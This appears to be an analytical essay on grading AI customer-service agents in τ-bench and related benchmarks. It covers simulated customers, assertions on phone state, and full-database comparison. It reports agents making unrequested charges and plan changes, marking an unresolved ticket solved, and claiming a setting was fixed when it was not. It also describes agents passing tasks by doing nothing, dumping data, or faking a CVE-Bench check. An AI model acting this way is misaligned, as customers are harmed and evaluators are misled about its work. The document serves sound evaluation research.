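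Jain and Sandhu's results suggest the opposite. They scored each customer on whether it followed every applicable instruction, and all seven models did worst in telecom, where 22% to 75% of runs contained a violation. The most common violation across the four domains was giving information before the agent asked for it, such as opening the call with a name and phone number. Barres and colleagues' annotators recorded no cases of this in telecom. The two studies used different models and different standards, so neither rate is a fixed property of the domain.

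Across all domains, Jain and Sandhu found a violation in 24.4% of the runs that the agent passed. Early disclosure barely changed the pass rate, but it saved the agent about one tool call per successful run, so the test was slightly easier. However, the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the criteria and graded the runs, and only one of the two authors audited a sample.

Part of the difficulty is that most simulated customers keep no separate record of which goals remain. They reread the script and the conversation and write the next message in one step. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) names ending the conversation too early as one consequence. Its simulated customer keeps an explicit stack of goals and removes one only when the conversation has satisfied it. With a large Qwen3 model as the customer, the customer's score for correct behavior rose from 73.1 to 91.3 in retail and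 from 75.1 to 87.0 in airline. The agent's success rate rose from 50.4% to 64.4% in retail but fell from 47.2% to 42.4% in airline, so a better-behaved customer can raise or lower the agent's score. The same Qwen3 model was also the agent and the judge of behavior, which makes the exact gains less certain.

### Simulated customers compared with people

A simulated customer can follow its script perfectly and still behave unlike a person. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared simulated customers with people on ten dimensions and found consistent differences. Two studies from 2026 then used human participants in τ-bench.

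Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer across all 165 tasks, with three people per task. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the runs with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. The simulators were wordier and more polite than people, volunteered more details and complained less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% of people's.

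*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The 18 retail tasks covered six levels of difficulty, measured by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of runs on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and in 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with the simulator 60% of the time. Simulated customers therefore don't make every task easier. Changing only the model that played the customer also moved the agent's success rate on the full retail set from 67.0% to 75.9%.

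Zhou, Sun and colleagues also asked their participants whether the agent had succeeded. They judged 33% of the passed runs unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of the failed runs successful. This doesn't show that the participants were right, because a customer can't see the shop's database and may be content with a refund that went to the wrong card. But the original τ-bench tasks contained errors, so some successful runs were surely marked as failures. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it was more generous than people about the quality of the interaction but slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

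None of this measures how readily a customer accepts a false claim that the problem is fixed, and there seems to be no published study comparing people and simulators on this. The nearest evidence comes from tasks other than customer service. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, replayed real sessions in which people had agents build things such as web apps and documents. They instructed some simulated users to approve work despite errors or missing requirements, and found that existing measures of simulator quality often failed to detect the change. One set of measures, VISTA, almost always scored these users higher than the unmodified ones. The researchers' own measure separated the modified group from the unmodified one perfectly when every user in the modified group had the instruction, but did no better than chance when half or fewer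 had it. A simulator that only occasionally accepts a bad repair could therefore appear faultless. Because the researchers induced the fault, their results don't show how often it occurs naturally.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found something closer to the opposite problem. Huang compared people's replies with simulated ones in 1,777 real chatbot conversations where the assistant had just challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. When the assistant had endorsed a position that a language model judged incorrect, people objected 12% of the time and the main GPT-based simulator objected 58% of the time. The simulator often corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Simulators evidently don't accept everything an assistant says, although language models labeled the data and the analysis by correctness was exploratory.

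This skepticism may not fully extend to repairs. A model can detect a false claim about black holes using its training, but it can't detect that John's VPN is still on without checking the phone. To test this directly, researchers could give people and simulated customers the same phone with one fault left, have the agent announce that everything is fixed, and count how many in each group end the conversation without checking.

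## Checking the final state of the customer's device

In telecom, many of the grader's tests on the simulated phone still check symptoms, such as whether the phone has service or whether a speed test returns "excellent". Passing such a test can nevertheless prove a repair if the phone's code keeps the symptom present until every fault in the task is fixed.

### How the generator builds a task

Barres and colleagues built the simulated phone before writing any tasks for it. They had a language model draft its data fields, its tools and a set of unit tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of code. Then they corrected the code by hand until all the tests passed. They built the company's records and the agent's tools the same way.

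Each component of a task, which Barres and colleagues call a subtask, has three lists of function calls:

- Initialization functions plant the fault, usually by changing a value in a database. One of them turns airplane mode on.
- Solution functions repair the fault. For airplane mode, this is the customer's tool for switching it on or off.
- Assertion functions test what must be true at the end, for instance that the phone's service status is "connected".

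Solution functions have to be tools that the agent or the customer can use, since otherwise nobody could solve the task. Initialization and assertion functions don't have to be tools, so the generator can introduce a fault that neither party has a tool to cause, and an assertion can test any value on the phone or in the company's records.

The *Banking Data And Task Explorer* follows a task through the public code. The generator starts with a working phone, enters the customer's details and runs the initialization functions. The solution functions then check the broken phone and return the tool calls that would repair it, each assigned to the agent or the customer. These calls become the reference solution. If a task has no repair, the reference solution is a transfer.

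The generator also writes the customer's script and may add a persona. One persona is a 41-year-old office administrator who easily handles ordinary phone settings. Another is a 64-year-old retired librarian who doesn't understand terms like "VPN". Agents tended to do better with the administrator, but the phone has to pass the same assertions regardless of persona.

The generator tests each task on a fresh simulator before accepting it, so every accepted task has at least one solution. According to the *Explorer*, the generator first confirms that everything works, then plants the faults, replays the reference solution, and confirms that the phone is fixed and all the assertions hold.

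### From 15 groups to 114 tasks

Some subtasks can't occur together. A phone can't prefer 2G and 3G at the same time, for example, so if the generator added both faults, the second would overwrite the first and the task would list a fault the phone didn't have. Two subtasks that relied on the airplane mode switch would also clash, because the replay would turn airplane mode off and then on again. Barres and colleagues put mutually exclusive or alternative subtasks into the same group, and a task takes at most one from each group.

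Each combination takes one subtask or none from each group, so a group with m subtasks has m + 1 choices. The number of combinations is the product of these choices over all the groups. For example, three groups with one, one and two subtasks give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, including one with no faults.

Telecom has 15 groups of subtasks. Even with only one subtask in each group, mixing them freely would give 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations, but the generator produces only 2,285 tasks because it restricts the mixing. It composes a separate family of tasks for each of three complaints, and the *Explorer* describes further rules, such as requiring a picture-message task to include at least one fault specific to picture messages.

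The three complaints build on one another. Picture messages need mobile data, and mobile data needs service, so an agent dealing with a failed picture message may first have to repair the layers underneath. Barres and colleagues kept 114 tasks, 5% of the total, chosen to balance the complaints and the number of subtasks:

| Complaint | Tasks kept | Subtasks per task | Actions needed, average | Actions needed, range |
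|---|---|---|---|---|
| No service | 29 | 2 to 5 | 2.3 | 1 to 8 |
| Mobile data | 36 | 2 to 7 | 4.3 | 2 to 8 |
| Picture messages | 49 | 2 to 9 | 6.0 | 2 to 12 |

A task with two subtasks that needs only one action is presumably one that ends in a transfer.

Anyone who downloads the benchmark should check which tasks they are running. In the copy of the code that the *Explorer* describes, the file that should hold the sample of 114 tasks is identical to the file with all 2,285. Another file has 20 tasks with one fault each, all easier than any in the sample.

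### One phone in four states

The task with airplane mode and the loose SIM card has only one assertion, that the service status is "connected". Its reference solution turns airplane mode off and then reseats the card. With two settings that can each be right or wrong, the phone has four possible states:

| Airplane mode | SIM card | Faults left | Service | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Loose | 2 | None | Fails |
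| Off | Loose | 1 | None | Fails |
| On | Seated | 1 | None, presumably | Should fail |
| Off | Seated | 0 | Full signal, 5G | Passes |

Barres and colleagues publish two runs of this task, one with a simulated customer and one in which the agent operates the phone itself. Both runs turn off airplane mode first, so neither reaches the third row, which is inferred from what airplane mode does on a real phone.

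If the inference is right, the assertion passes in exactly one of the four states, the one where no fault remains. For these two settings, the criterion would then be neither too loose nor too strict.

### Why a signal can prove a repair

In an ordinary help-desk system, the person handling a ticket can set its status to "resolved" without working on the fault. A benchmark that graded agents on that status would not measure whether they fixed the fault.

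The phone's service status works differently. In the published run, neither turning off airplane mode nor reseating the card set the signal directly. The simulator worked it out from the phone's settings, roughly like this:

connected = (airplane mode is off) and (SIM card is seated) and (line is active) and ...

If every fault in the task makes at least one of these terms false, the phone can be connected only when all the faults are gone, so the agent can't remove the symptom without fixing its causes.

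This argument holds only if every fault in the task affects the result and no tool can write the result directly. Mobile-data tasks use the speed test to meet the first condition. The two repairs in the published task don't write the result directly, but the phone has 15 tools that change its state, and the guarantee would fail if even one of them could set the service status.

An assertion about the phone can also confirm a repair made in the company's records. If a customer is abroad and the company hasn't enabled roaming on the line, the phone can't connect until the agent changes those records. Barres and colleagues link the phone's database to the company's so that this change lets the phone roam and connect.

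A task author could instead assert each setting directly, such as that airplane mode is off. This is simple and doesn't depend on the formula being correct, but it fails any agent that uses a legitimate repair the author didn't expect. Suppose a customer has used up her data allowance and would accept either 2 GB of extra data or a larger plan. An assertion that the agent added 2 GB would fail an agent that moved her to a larger plan, whereas requiring an "excellent" speed test result would accept both repairs. Where only one repair is possible, a task can safely check both the setting and the speed, as the subtask for switched-off mobile data does.

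### Which half-repaired phones the generator tests

Everything so far assumes that the simulated phone's code is correct. A language model drafted it, so the formula for service status could be missing a term. Suppose the simulator ignored airplane mode and set the service status from the SIM card alone. An agent that only had the customer reseat the card would then pass with airplane mode still on.

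Barres and colleagues verify that each task stays unresolved until all the solution functions have run, but this may not catch the bug. According to the *Explorer*, the generator sorts the subtasks by name, so the fix for "airplane_mode_on" comes before the fix for "unseat_sim_card". A replay in that order would go as follows:

1. Both faults are present, and the phone has no service because the card is loose.
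2. Airplane mode is off, and the phone still has no service because the card is loose.
3. The card is seated, and the phone has service.

A phone without the bug behaves in exactly the same way. Only a replay that reseated the card first would reveal the problem.

As the number of faults grows, a replay in a single order covers a smaller share of the incomplete states. For nine faults with one-step repairs, it passes through 9 of 511. If we assume that an additional repair never turns a passing phone into a failing one, a phone that fails with eight repairs done must also have failed at every earlier step. Checking the first eight states therefore adds nothing, and the whole replay proves only that the last repair is necessary.

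A better choice is to leave out one repair at a time. This also takes nine states, but each one tests a different repair. If the phone fails in all nine, then under the same assumption it also fails when several repairs are missing, so checking these nine covers all 511.

The assumption may not hold for every task, because some repairs interact or have to happen in a certain order. But the generator could test every incomplete combination of repairs. If each subtask counts as one repair, the 114 tasks have 6,770 incomplete combinations in total. Even a task with 12 separate actions has only 4,095. A program could test them by changing settings and running the assertions, without a language model.

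The danger is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. The generator forms every permitted combination of subtasks, so most half-repaired phones are also the starting point of another task. For example, a phone with a seated card and airplane mode on is in the same state as a phone whose only fault is airplane mode, and the full set of 2,285 tasks should include that one. "Not resolved until all solution functions are applied" must at least mean that each task starts unresolved. If Barres and colleagues confirmed this for all 2,285 tasks, they also tested the third row of the table and would have found the imagined bug.

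This reasoning fails where the smaller task has a different assertion. For example, a picture-message task can combine airplane mode with a Wi-Fi Calling problem. Once the customer has solved the Wi-Fi Calling problem, only airplane mode remains. A task with that single fault belongs to the "no service" family, where the assertion checks whether the phone has service, not whether it can send a picture. So checking the smaller task's starting state doesn't test the picture-message assertion. The reasoning also assumes that a repaired phone is identical to one that was never broken, which isn't quite true if the repair was to buy more data.

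The *Explorer* mentions no test of half-repaired phones. Its account of the verification goes straight from planting the faults to replaying the complete solution.

The success rates of gpt-4.1 and o4-mini fell as the number of subtasks rose, and were close to zero for tasks that needed more than seven actions. This is indirect evidence that the assertions don't miss many faults, since adding faults would otherwise hardly have made the tasks harder. But the success rates are averages over dozens of tasks, so the assertions could still miss one or two subtasks.

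None of these replays covers repairs that use other tools. To find out whether some unexpected call satisfies an assertion, a program would have to search through sequences of calls and flag any after which the assertions pass although a fault remains. The agent has 6 tools that change something and the customer has 15, so, ignoring arguments, there are 21² = 441 sequences of two calls and 21³ = 9,261 of three. The search would soon become too large to complete for longer sequences or tools with many possible arguments, but the workarounds an agent is most likely to find by accident are those that take only one or two steps.

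### Changes that the assertions leave out

An assertion about the phone's state can't detect side effects such as the plan change that John refused. In the SIM card task, too, an agent could move the customer to a more expensive plan and still pass.

An agent can also sell a customer data he doesn't need. John, from the mobile-data script, is willing to add 2.0 GB "if necessary", but it isn't necessary if his phone's only faults are a slow VPN and Data Saver being switched on. If the agent sells him the 2 GB anyway and then fixes both faults, his speed test will still be excellent.

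The agent can also change the wrong line. John's account in the published run has three lines, and the company's records list the one ending in 2001 before his own, which ends in 2002. In a task where he has used up his data allowance, an agent might add data to the line ending in 2001, find that the speed test hasn't improved, and then add data to John's line. John pays twice, but his phone is in the same state as after a single purchase.

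Whether such runs pass depends on each task's assertions. The published examples check the service status, whether mobile data is on, and the speed test result, none of which would detect the unwanted plan or the second purchase. According to the *Explorer*, a subtask can also have extra assertions, and the subtask for an exhausted allowance could well have one that checks how much data the agent added. An assertion about the amount on John's line would still miss the purchase on the other line.

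Task authors could cover these cases, because an assertion function can read any value. They could require that John's plan is the same as at the start, that his line has gained no more than 2 GB, and that his other lines have gained nothing. But they have to think of each side effect in advance. Comparing the entire database, as in the airline and retail domains, covers side effects that nobody anticipated, although it has its own problems.

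Such changes may not be rare, even among capable agents. Sierra observed models adding unapproved actions in banking, and if they do the same in telecom, some of their passes include charges or changes that the customer would dispute. A score close to 100% therefore shows that nearly all the phones worked at the end, but it is much weaker evidence that the customers would accept every charge and change.

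### Tasks that start from the solution

Barres and colleagues choose the faults first and derive the repair from them. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, TASTE, that works in the opposite direction to generate new and harder tasks for the three older domains. It first samples a plausible sequence of tool calls. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then invents a customer who would need those calls and fills in the databases so that the calls make sense.

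TASTE chooses the repairs first and then relies on a model to plant the matching faults in the phone, so a reference solution can include a repair for a fault that was never planted. τ²-bench's own generator avoids this error because it includes a repair only when a function has planted the matching fault.

Ido Levy, a generated telecom customer, has no service and an overdue bill of $85. He agrees to pay it, then mentions that he dropped his phone earlier and asks whether he should take the SIM card out and put it back in. If the model that generated the task didn't set the card as loose at the start, reseating it changes nothing, and an agent can skip this supposed part of the solution and still pass. The printed task doesn't include the phone's starting state, so a reader can't tell whether the card was ever loose.

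Leaving a fault out of the starting state does more damage when the repair toggles a setting. Suppose the reference calls include one that toggles airplane mode, but the model leaves airplane mode off at the start. The call then turns it on. Keren and colleagues count a task as solved when the end state matches the one that the reference calls produce. The expected end state would have airplane mode on, so an agent that left the customer with a working phone would fail.

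The instructions to the model require the phone to be in a state that matches the symptom the customer reports. If a repair toggles a setting, that setting has to start in the opposite position so that the repair has an effect. The phone's database also copies some of the company's values, such as whether the line is active and whether the customer has exceeded the data allowance, and these copies have to match the company's records. Otherwise, a phone might have no service because of a suspension that the agent can't find.

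These rules are sentences in a prompt, and the model may overlook them. The prompt therefore ends by having the model check its own output, and several further checks follow:

- A program confirms that every call has its arguments, that the records it refers to exist, that the database has the right format, and that the reference calls run successfully. This won't necessarily catch a needless repair, because reseating a card that is already in place can run without an error.
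- A language model reviews the task against the company's policy. Its instructions include rejecting a task if a setting doesn't start in the opposite position to the one the repair should produce.
- An agent attempts the task with the reference calls as hints, some of their arguments missing and their order possibly shuffled. The task survives if the agent succeeds.

Keren and colleagues tested this last check on original airline and retail tasks, counting a task as invalid if a later correction had changed it substantially. In retail, 97% of the tasks that the check accepted were valid, but only 9 of the 86 tasks were invalid, so accepting every task would have given about 90%. The check accepted 83% of the valid retail tasks, or about 64, so it must also have accepted about two of the nine invalid ones. In airline, it rejected all eight invalid tasks. Keren and colleagues report no such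 test for telecom, the only domain in which the customer has a phone.

They also inspected every generated task that none of their agents had solved, including seven in telecom, and judged all of them valid. This is a sensible way to look for impossible tasks and would probably have exposed one that required a phone to be in airplane mode. But a task is easier when one of its repairs is unnecessary, so every agent is unlikely to have failed a task with that defect.

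With one simulated customer, Gemini 3 Flash scored 90% on the corrected telecom tasks but 55% on the generated ones. With another, it scored 94% and 61%. Repairs that change nothing can't explain these drops, because if some of the generated tasks do contain one, the scores would be lower still without those tasks.

A program could find unnecessary calls in the reference solution by replaying it once for each call, with that call left out. If the phone and the records end up the same, the call was unnecessary. This test would miss a toggle that breaks the phone, because leaving it out changes the end state. To catch that, the generator would also have to run an assertion on the phone's state after the full reference solution, as τ²-bench's generator does.

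## Comparing the company's records with an expected end state

Comparing the whole database with an expected end state catches side effects that no assertion covers, but it can fail a correct run over a harmless difference.

### Replaying the reference solution

The grader first has to know what the database should contain after a correct run. It can work this out from the reference solution:

1. Load a clean copy of the database as it was before the conversation.
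2. Run the calls of the reference solution on that copy, with no agent or customer involved. The result is the target state.
3. Compare the target state with the database that the agent left behind.
4. Pass the run if the two are identical.

The copy has to be clean because the agent has already changed the original. Replaying a refund on the original would refund the item twice or return an error.

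Replay also requires that the same tool call on the same database always have the same effect. The tools in τ-bench are ordinary Python functions that meet this condition. If a refund tool assigned each refund a random ID number, two correct databases would not match.

*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) presents a benchmark of 420 office tasks, each a written request from an employee. The benchmark replays the agent's calls as well as the reference calls, each set in its own fresh environment, and compares the two results.

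The alternative is to store a finished target database with each task. Replay keeps the target up to date. If the developers correct a price in the starting data, the next replay uses the new price, while a stored copy would still contain the old one. However, replay can't reveal a faulty tool, because the same tools produce both databases. If the refund tool paid back $4 instead of $40, it would do so in both, and the run would pass.

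### A refund and an unrequested credit

Suppose a customer, Lena, has bought a kettle for $40 and a mug for $12. She wants to return the kettle and get the money back on her credit card. The reference solution is one call that refunds the kettle to the card. The table shows the relevant part of the database before the conversation, in the target state, and after three different runs:

| Field | Before | Target | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
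|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Delivered | Refunded | Refunded | Refunded | Refunded |
| Mug | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
| Paid back to card | $0 | $40 | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| Store credit | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10 | $40 |
| Verdict | | | Pass | Fail | Fail |

In run 1, the agent makes the right refund. In run 2, it makes the same refund and adds a $10 apology credit that Lena didn't request and the shop's policy doesn't provide for. In run 3, it refunds the right item in the wrong way.

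An assertion that the kettle has been refunded would pass all three runs. Adding an assertion about the card would catch run 3 but not run 2. To catch the extra credit, the author would have to think of checking store credit, and likewise the mug, Lena's address and every other customer's orders. The comparison covers all of these automatically.

The comparison covers only what the database contains at the end, though, so how much of the agent's conduct it can detect depends on what the database records. Suppose the agent grants the credit and then removes it, returning the balance to $0. If the database stores only the balance, the run passes. If it also keeps a list of transactions, both entries remain and the run fails.

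### Three versions of the comparison

Because τ-bench accepts only one end state per task, the customer's script has to specify even details such as the payment method. Yao and colleagues point out that if the script doesn't mention one, the simulated customer might choose a credit card in one run and something else in the next, so the databases would differ even if the agent did everything right.

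*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents in 213 scenarios from airline customer service, human resources and IT support. Each scenario has a target database and a decision tree that settles the caller's choices in advance. The grader writes the database from the end of the run and the target database in a standard form, then computes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the data changes. The run passes this check if the hashes match. If they don't, the program lists the differences between the databases, since the hashes don't show them.

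A match shows that the agent's tool calls led to the correct database. Different calls can lead to the same database, so a match doesn't strictly show that the agent made exactly the correct calls, as Bogavelli and colleagues say it does.

The hash comparison excludes the caller's login status because some scenarios allow several valid ways to log in. A separate check requires every expected login entry to be present but allows extra ones.

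They also argue that a failed comparison is unambiguously the agent's fault. That holds only if the simulated caller follows the script, so language models review the caller in every conversation before grading. Across four of the tested systems, 12% of the trials had to be rerun, nearly always because the caller had departed from the script. The reviewing model flagged 714 trials for such behavior, and in 64% of them the caller had ended the conversation too early. A benchmark with the same strict comparison but no such review would count many of the caller's errors against the agent.

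*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance and internal support at two companies. A program checks whether the final database matches a single target state, then reports any differences field by field. This comparison is the only success criterion for 477 of the tasks. The other 30 also have a requirement for the agent's final message.

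For a retail return, Li and colleagues say the comparison should reject effects such as refunding the wrong item, granting an ineligible refund, opening a duplicate ticket or giving the ticket the wrong status. The program doesn't need a complete list of such effects, because any difference from the target fails the run.

One published failure closely resembles a fix that only hides the fault. A customer's $745 stand mixer is stuck at a distribution center and 15 days late. She demands a refund or a discount, but the policy allows neither. The agent opens a ticket about the parcel, then marks it as solved even though the mixer still hasn't arrived. In the expected end state, the ticket is on hold until the carrier resolves the problem. Checking only that a ticket existed would have passed this run.

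The field reports also show what kinds of mistakes agents make. Li and colleagues analyzed 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 67% of them, the conversation ended normally, the agent had called at least one tool that changes data, and the last tool response contained no explicit error. Without the comparison, these runs could easily have looked successful.

An unintended extra effect appeared in 43% of the failed runs. A grader without side-effect detection would still have failed many of these runs, because most failures had more than one kind of error. Since 78% contained a wrong value, an extra effect can have been the only error in at most about a fifth of the failures. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they classified the database failures of their best configuration by cause: 60% involved the wrong record or value, 28% a required change that the agent never made, and 11%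 redundant or duplicate writes. Runs whose only error is an extra change are therefore probably a minority of failures, but assertions about the repair would miss them.

### Why a complete comparison tends to be too strict

Two of the rules in Zhu and colleagues' checklist are hard to satisfy together. A comparison should accept every state that success can produce, but it should also check the irrelevant fields, and each additional field gives two correct runs another way to differ. Suppose Lena's refund record also contains a reason code, a priority level and a choice of email or postal receipt, each with two acceptable values. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 correct end states, and a comparison with a single target rejects seven of them. If the agent also writes a note in its own words, no list of correct states can be complete. Leaving these fields out of the comparison would prevent these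 false failures, but the comparison would then miss any errors in them.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding tasks with several defensible outcomes. This makes grading simple and reproducible. It also means the benchmark can't show how an agent handles a request with more than one good answer.

The login check in EVA-Bench instead relaxes the comparison for one part of the database. This works because an extra login entry does no harm. The same check would be a mistake for Lena's account. If the shop stored each credit as a separate entry, the check would allow the unrequested $10 as an extra entry, and run 2 would pass.

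Free text needs a different check because an agent will rarely choose exactly the same words as the reference solution. In OfficePrism, where the reference solutions of 104 tasks write text in Chinese, Liu and colleagues normalize 24 text fields before comparing the databases and have a language model judge the text separately. The model accepts different wording but rejects invented facts, missing text and changed meaning. This prevents many false failures, but the verdict depends partly on a model's judgement, which can vary. Li and colleagues limit model-judged requirements to 30 tasks for that reason.

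Timestamps can also cause false failures. In one Thinkingbox task, the target state includes the exact second of a ticket's last update. If the simulated clock advances during the conversation, an agent that takes one more step than the reference solution could set the right status but fail because the update time differs. The benchmark has to ignore such fields when comparing states or keep the clock fixed.

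The rule about trivial changes addresses the opposite error, a target that is too easy to reach. CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, has a task in which the attacker makes a database pause by running a SLEEP command. The original grader only searched the database log for that command, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query, even if the database never ran it. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw inflated measured performance by 32.5%. Lena's refund is harder to fake because the target specifies the order, the item, the amount and the card. If the target is an unchanged database, an agent can reach it by doing nothing.

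### An auto-reply that stayed on

A comparison can cover every field and still miss an error if it ignores the type of a value. In one OfficePrism task, an employee back from leave asks the agent to turn off her email auto-reply. The agent, Claude Code running the Kimi K3 model, finds two email accounts, correctly chooses the active one over an archived alias, and calls the right tool to change the setting.

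The auto-reply setting should be a Boolean, which is either true or false, but the agent sends the text "False" instead of the Boolean false. The tool accepts it without an error, and the agent reports success, quoting the updated record as evidence. But in Python and many other programming languages, any text that isn't empty counts as true, even "False", so a program that reads the setting this way will keep sending the auto-reply.

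The language model judging the interaction passed it. This is understandable, because the agent chose the right account and tool, and the record appears to show auto-reply as off. Liu and colleagues credit a type-sensitive check of the final database with exposing the error. The target state contains the Boolean false, while the agent's database contains text.

Some comparisons would have missed the difference between the text "False" and the Boolean False. A program that converts both values to text before comparing them may get "False" twice and pass the run. Hashing the databases after such a conversion has the same weakness. JSON, a common format for storing data, preserves the difference because it puts text in quotation marks and writes Booleans without them.

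The tool is partly at fault, since it could have rejected the text and given the agent a chance to correct it. Whether the auto-reply stays on also depends on the email program, because one that converts the word "False" to a Boolean before using it would turn the auto-reply off. A grader should therefore be as strict about types as the software that will use the data.

### Combining assertions with a limit on other changes

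Exact comparison works best when the script allows only one correct outcome and the agent fills in structured fields such as item numbers and amounts. Many refunds and bookings are like this. Assertions are better when several repairs would be acceptable or when settings can differ harmlessly, as on the simulated phone in telecom.

Many support tasks have both features. The agent can repair the fault in more than one way, but there are also many records it must leave alone. For these tasks, a grader can use assertions to test the repair and a separate rule to forbid other changes:

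pass = (all assertions hold) and (every changed field is on the task's allowed list and has an allowed value)

A field counts as changed if its value differs between the start and end of the run. This rule compares the end state with the starting state, so it doesn't need a single target end state. The agent can choose among the allowed values, but everything outside the list has to stay as it was.

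In John's mobile-data problem, his line is 1.5 GB over its allowance and a slow VPN is running on his phone. The assertion requires a speed test result of "excellent". The allowed list contains up to 2 GB of data added to John's own line, the resulting charge, and the settings on his phone. The reference solution for the exact comparison adds 2 GB and disconnects the VPN.

| What the agent does | Exact comparison | Assertion alone | Assertion and allowed list | Correct verdict |
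|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 GB, has John disconnect the VPN | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Does the same, but leaves the phone's Wi-Fi switched on | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Does the same, but also adds 2 GB to another line | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Moves John to a larger plan, has him disconnect the VPN | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Adds 2 GB, leaves the VPN on | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

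Only the combined criterion is correct in every row. The exact comparison fails a good repair because of the Wi-Fi setting, and the assertion alone passes the extra purchase and the unwanted plan.

One precedent for this kind of grading is AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. Li and colleagues point out that its tests accept alternative solutions while still detecting collateral changes.

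Listing the fields that a repair is allowed to change is difficult, because a legitimate repair often changes other fields as a consequence, such as the total on a bill. A list that omits these fields will fail correct repairs, but one that allows too many can let side effects through. Benchmark designers can replay several correct solutions, record which fields change, and review the result by hand.

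A task generator like the one in τ²-bench could do part of this by listing the allowed changes for each fault. The list for "data allowance used up" would include a data purchase, while the list for "slow VPN" would include only a change on the phone. If the slow VPN were the only fault in John's task, an agent that sold him 2 GB of data would fail.

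## Tasks in which the right outcome changes nothing

A customer may ask for something the company doesn't allow, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable, and decline. None of these steps changes the database, so its expected end state is the same as its starting state.

Benchmarks include requests that the agent should refuse, because otherwise an agent that granted everything could score well. Refusing is also ordinary support work, and the retail policy requires the agent to deny any request that breaks its rules. Sometimes the customer's own conditions mean that nothing should change. Ivan Hernandez will cancel his order only if the refund goes to a gift card, so he keeps the order if he paid by credit card.

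### How an agent passes by doing nothing

τ-bench multiplies two factors, one for the database and one for the facts that the agent must state. In a refusal task, the first factor is 1 as long as the database hasn't changed. If the task's authors listed no required facts, the second factor is 1 automatically, because the grader has nothing to search for. An agent that never looks up the ticket and never answers the customer therefore gets 1 × 1 = 1.

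Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that ended each task immediately. It passed 19 of the 50 original airline tasks (38%) and about 7 of the 115 retail tasks (6.0%). An agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

That 35% corresponds to 17 or 18 tasks, so GPT-4o must have failed at least one of the 19 that the silent agent passed. The obvious way to fail such a task is to change the database, which suggests that GPT-4o granted some requests it should have refused. Refusal tasks can therefore detect wrongful approvals. But an agent can pass them with almost any conduct that leaves the database unchanged, such as promising the customer a refund and never issuing it.

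Repeating the runs doesn't help, because the do-nothing agent's pass^k in airline is 38% for every k, while GPT-4o's can't rise above 35%.

The overall score also doesn't show which tasks an agent can do. Suppose two agents each pass 25 of the 50 airline tasks. The first passes all 19 tasks that an agent would pass by doing nothing, and 6 of the other 31. The second passes 10 of the 19 and 15 of the 31. Both score 50%, but the second agent completes more than twice as many of the tasks that require action.

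### Answers that an agent can guess

Requiring the agent to state a fact helps only if the agent is unlikely to produce that fact by accident. Some τ-bench tasks leave the database unchanged and require a text as short as "4". The grader searches for the text anywhere in the agent's messages, so a reply that repeats an order number such as W4284542 would satisfy this check. Ten random digits have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of containing a 4, but less than a 0.1% chance of containing a particular four-digit number.

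Requiring a longer text in the reply doesn't stop an agent from passing by listing everything. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that output all the data, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. That is one more airline task and about four more retail tasks than the silent agent passed. The extra passes came from tasks whose required text appears word for word in the database. They also fault τ-bench for not specifying how it handles negation, since a plain text search for "4" accepts "the answer is not 4" as correct.

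A number that the agent has to calculate is harder to copy. In Mei Davis's task, the 54.04 she would save by returning the bottle is presumably its price, which an agent can read from her order. The 41.64 she would save by exchanging the other two items is a difference between prices, so it probably isn't stored anywhere. Matching whole numbers instead of fragments would also prevent an order number that contains a 4 from satisfying a check for "4".

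A task's expected answer can also be miscalculated. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ²-bench customer who is cancelling two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader failed the run because the expected answer was "1628", a total that included reservations the customer was cancelling.

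### Whether later versions closed the gaps

There is no good evidence that later versions have fully closed either gap. In τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues kept the original database and communicated-information checks. They also added natural-language assertions and action matching, which could catch a silent agent, but only in tasks that use them.

The UK AI Security Institute maintains its own version of the benchmark, documented in Inspect Evals' *Tau2*. Airline tasks can have required tool calls and facts, as well as plain-language goals that a model grades. For retail, *Tau2* lists only tool calls and facts. Most banking tasks are scored on the final state of the database, but the rest require particular actions, so an agent that does nothing fails them. This scoring may differ in detail from that of the original code.

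The 2024 tasks still have both gaps. According to Future AGI, the repository for those tasks now opens with a warning that they are no longer updated. The published counts of task fixes in τ³-bench don't show whether any of the fixes addressed silent or guessing agents. Nobody seems to have published a do-nothing score for τ²-bench or τ³-bench, although producing one would take very little work.

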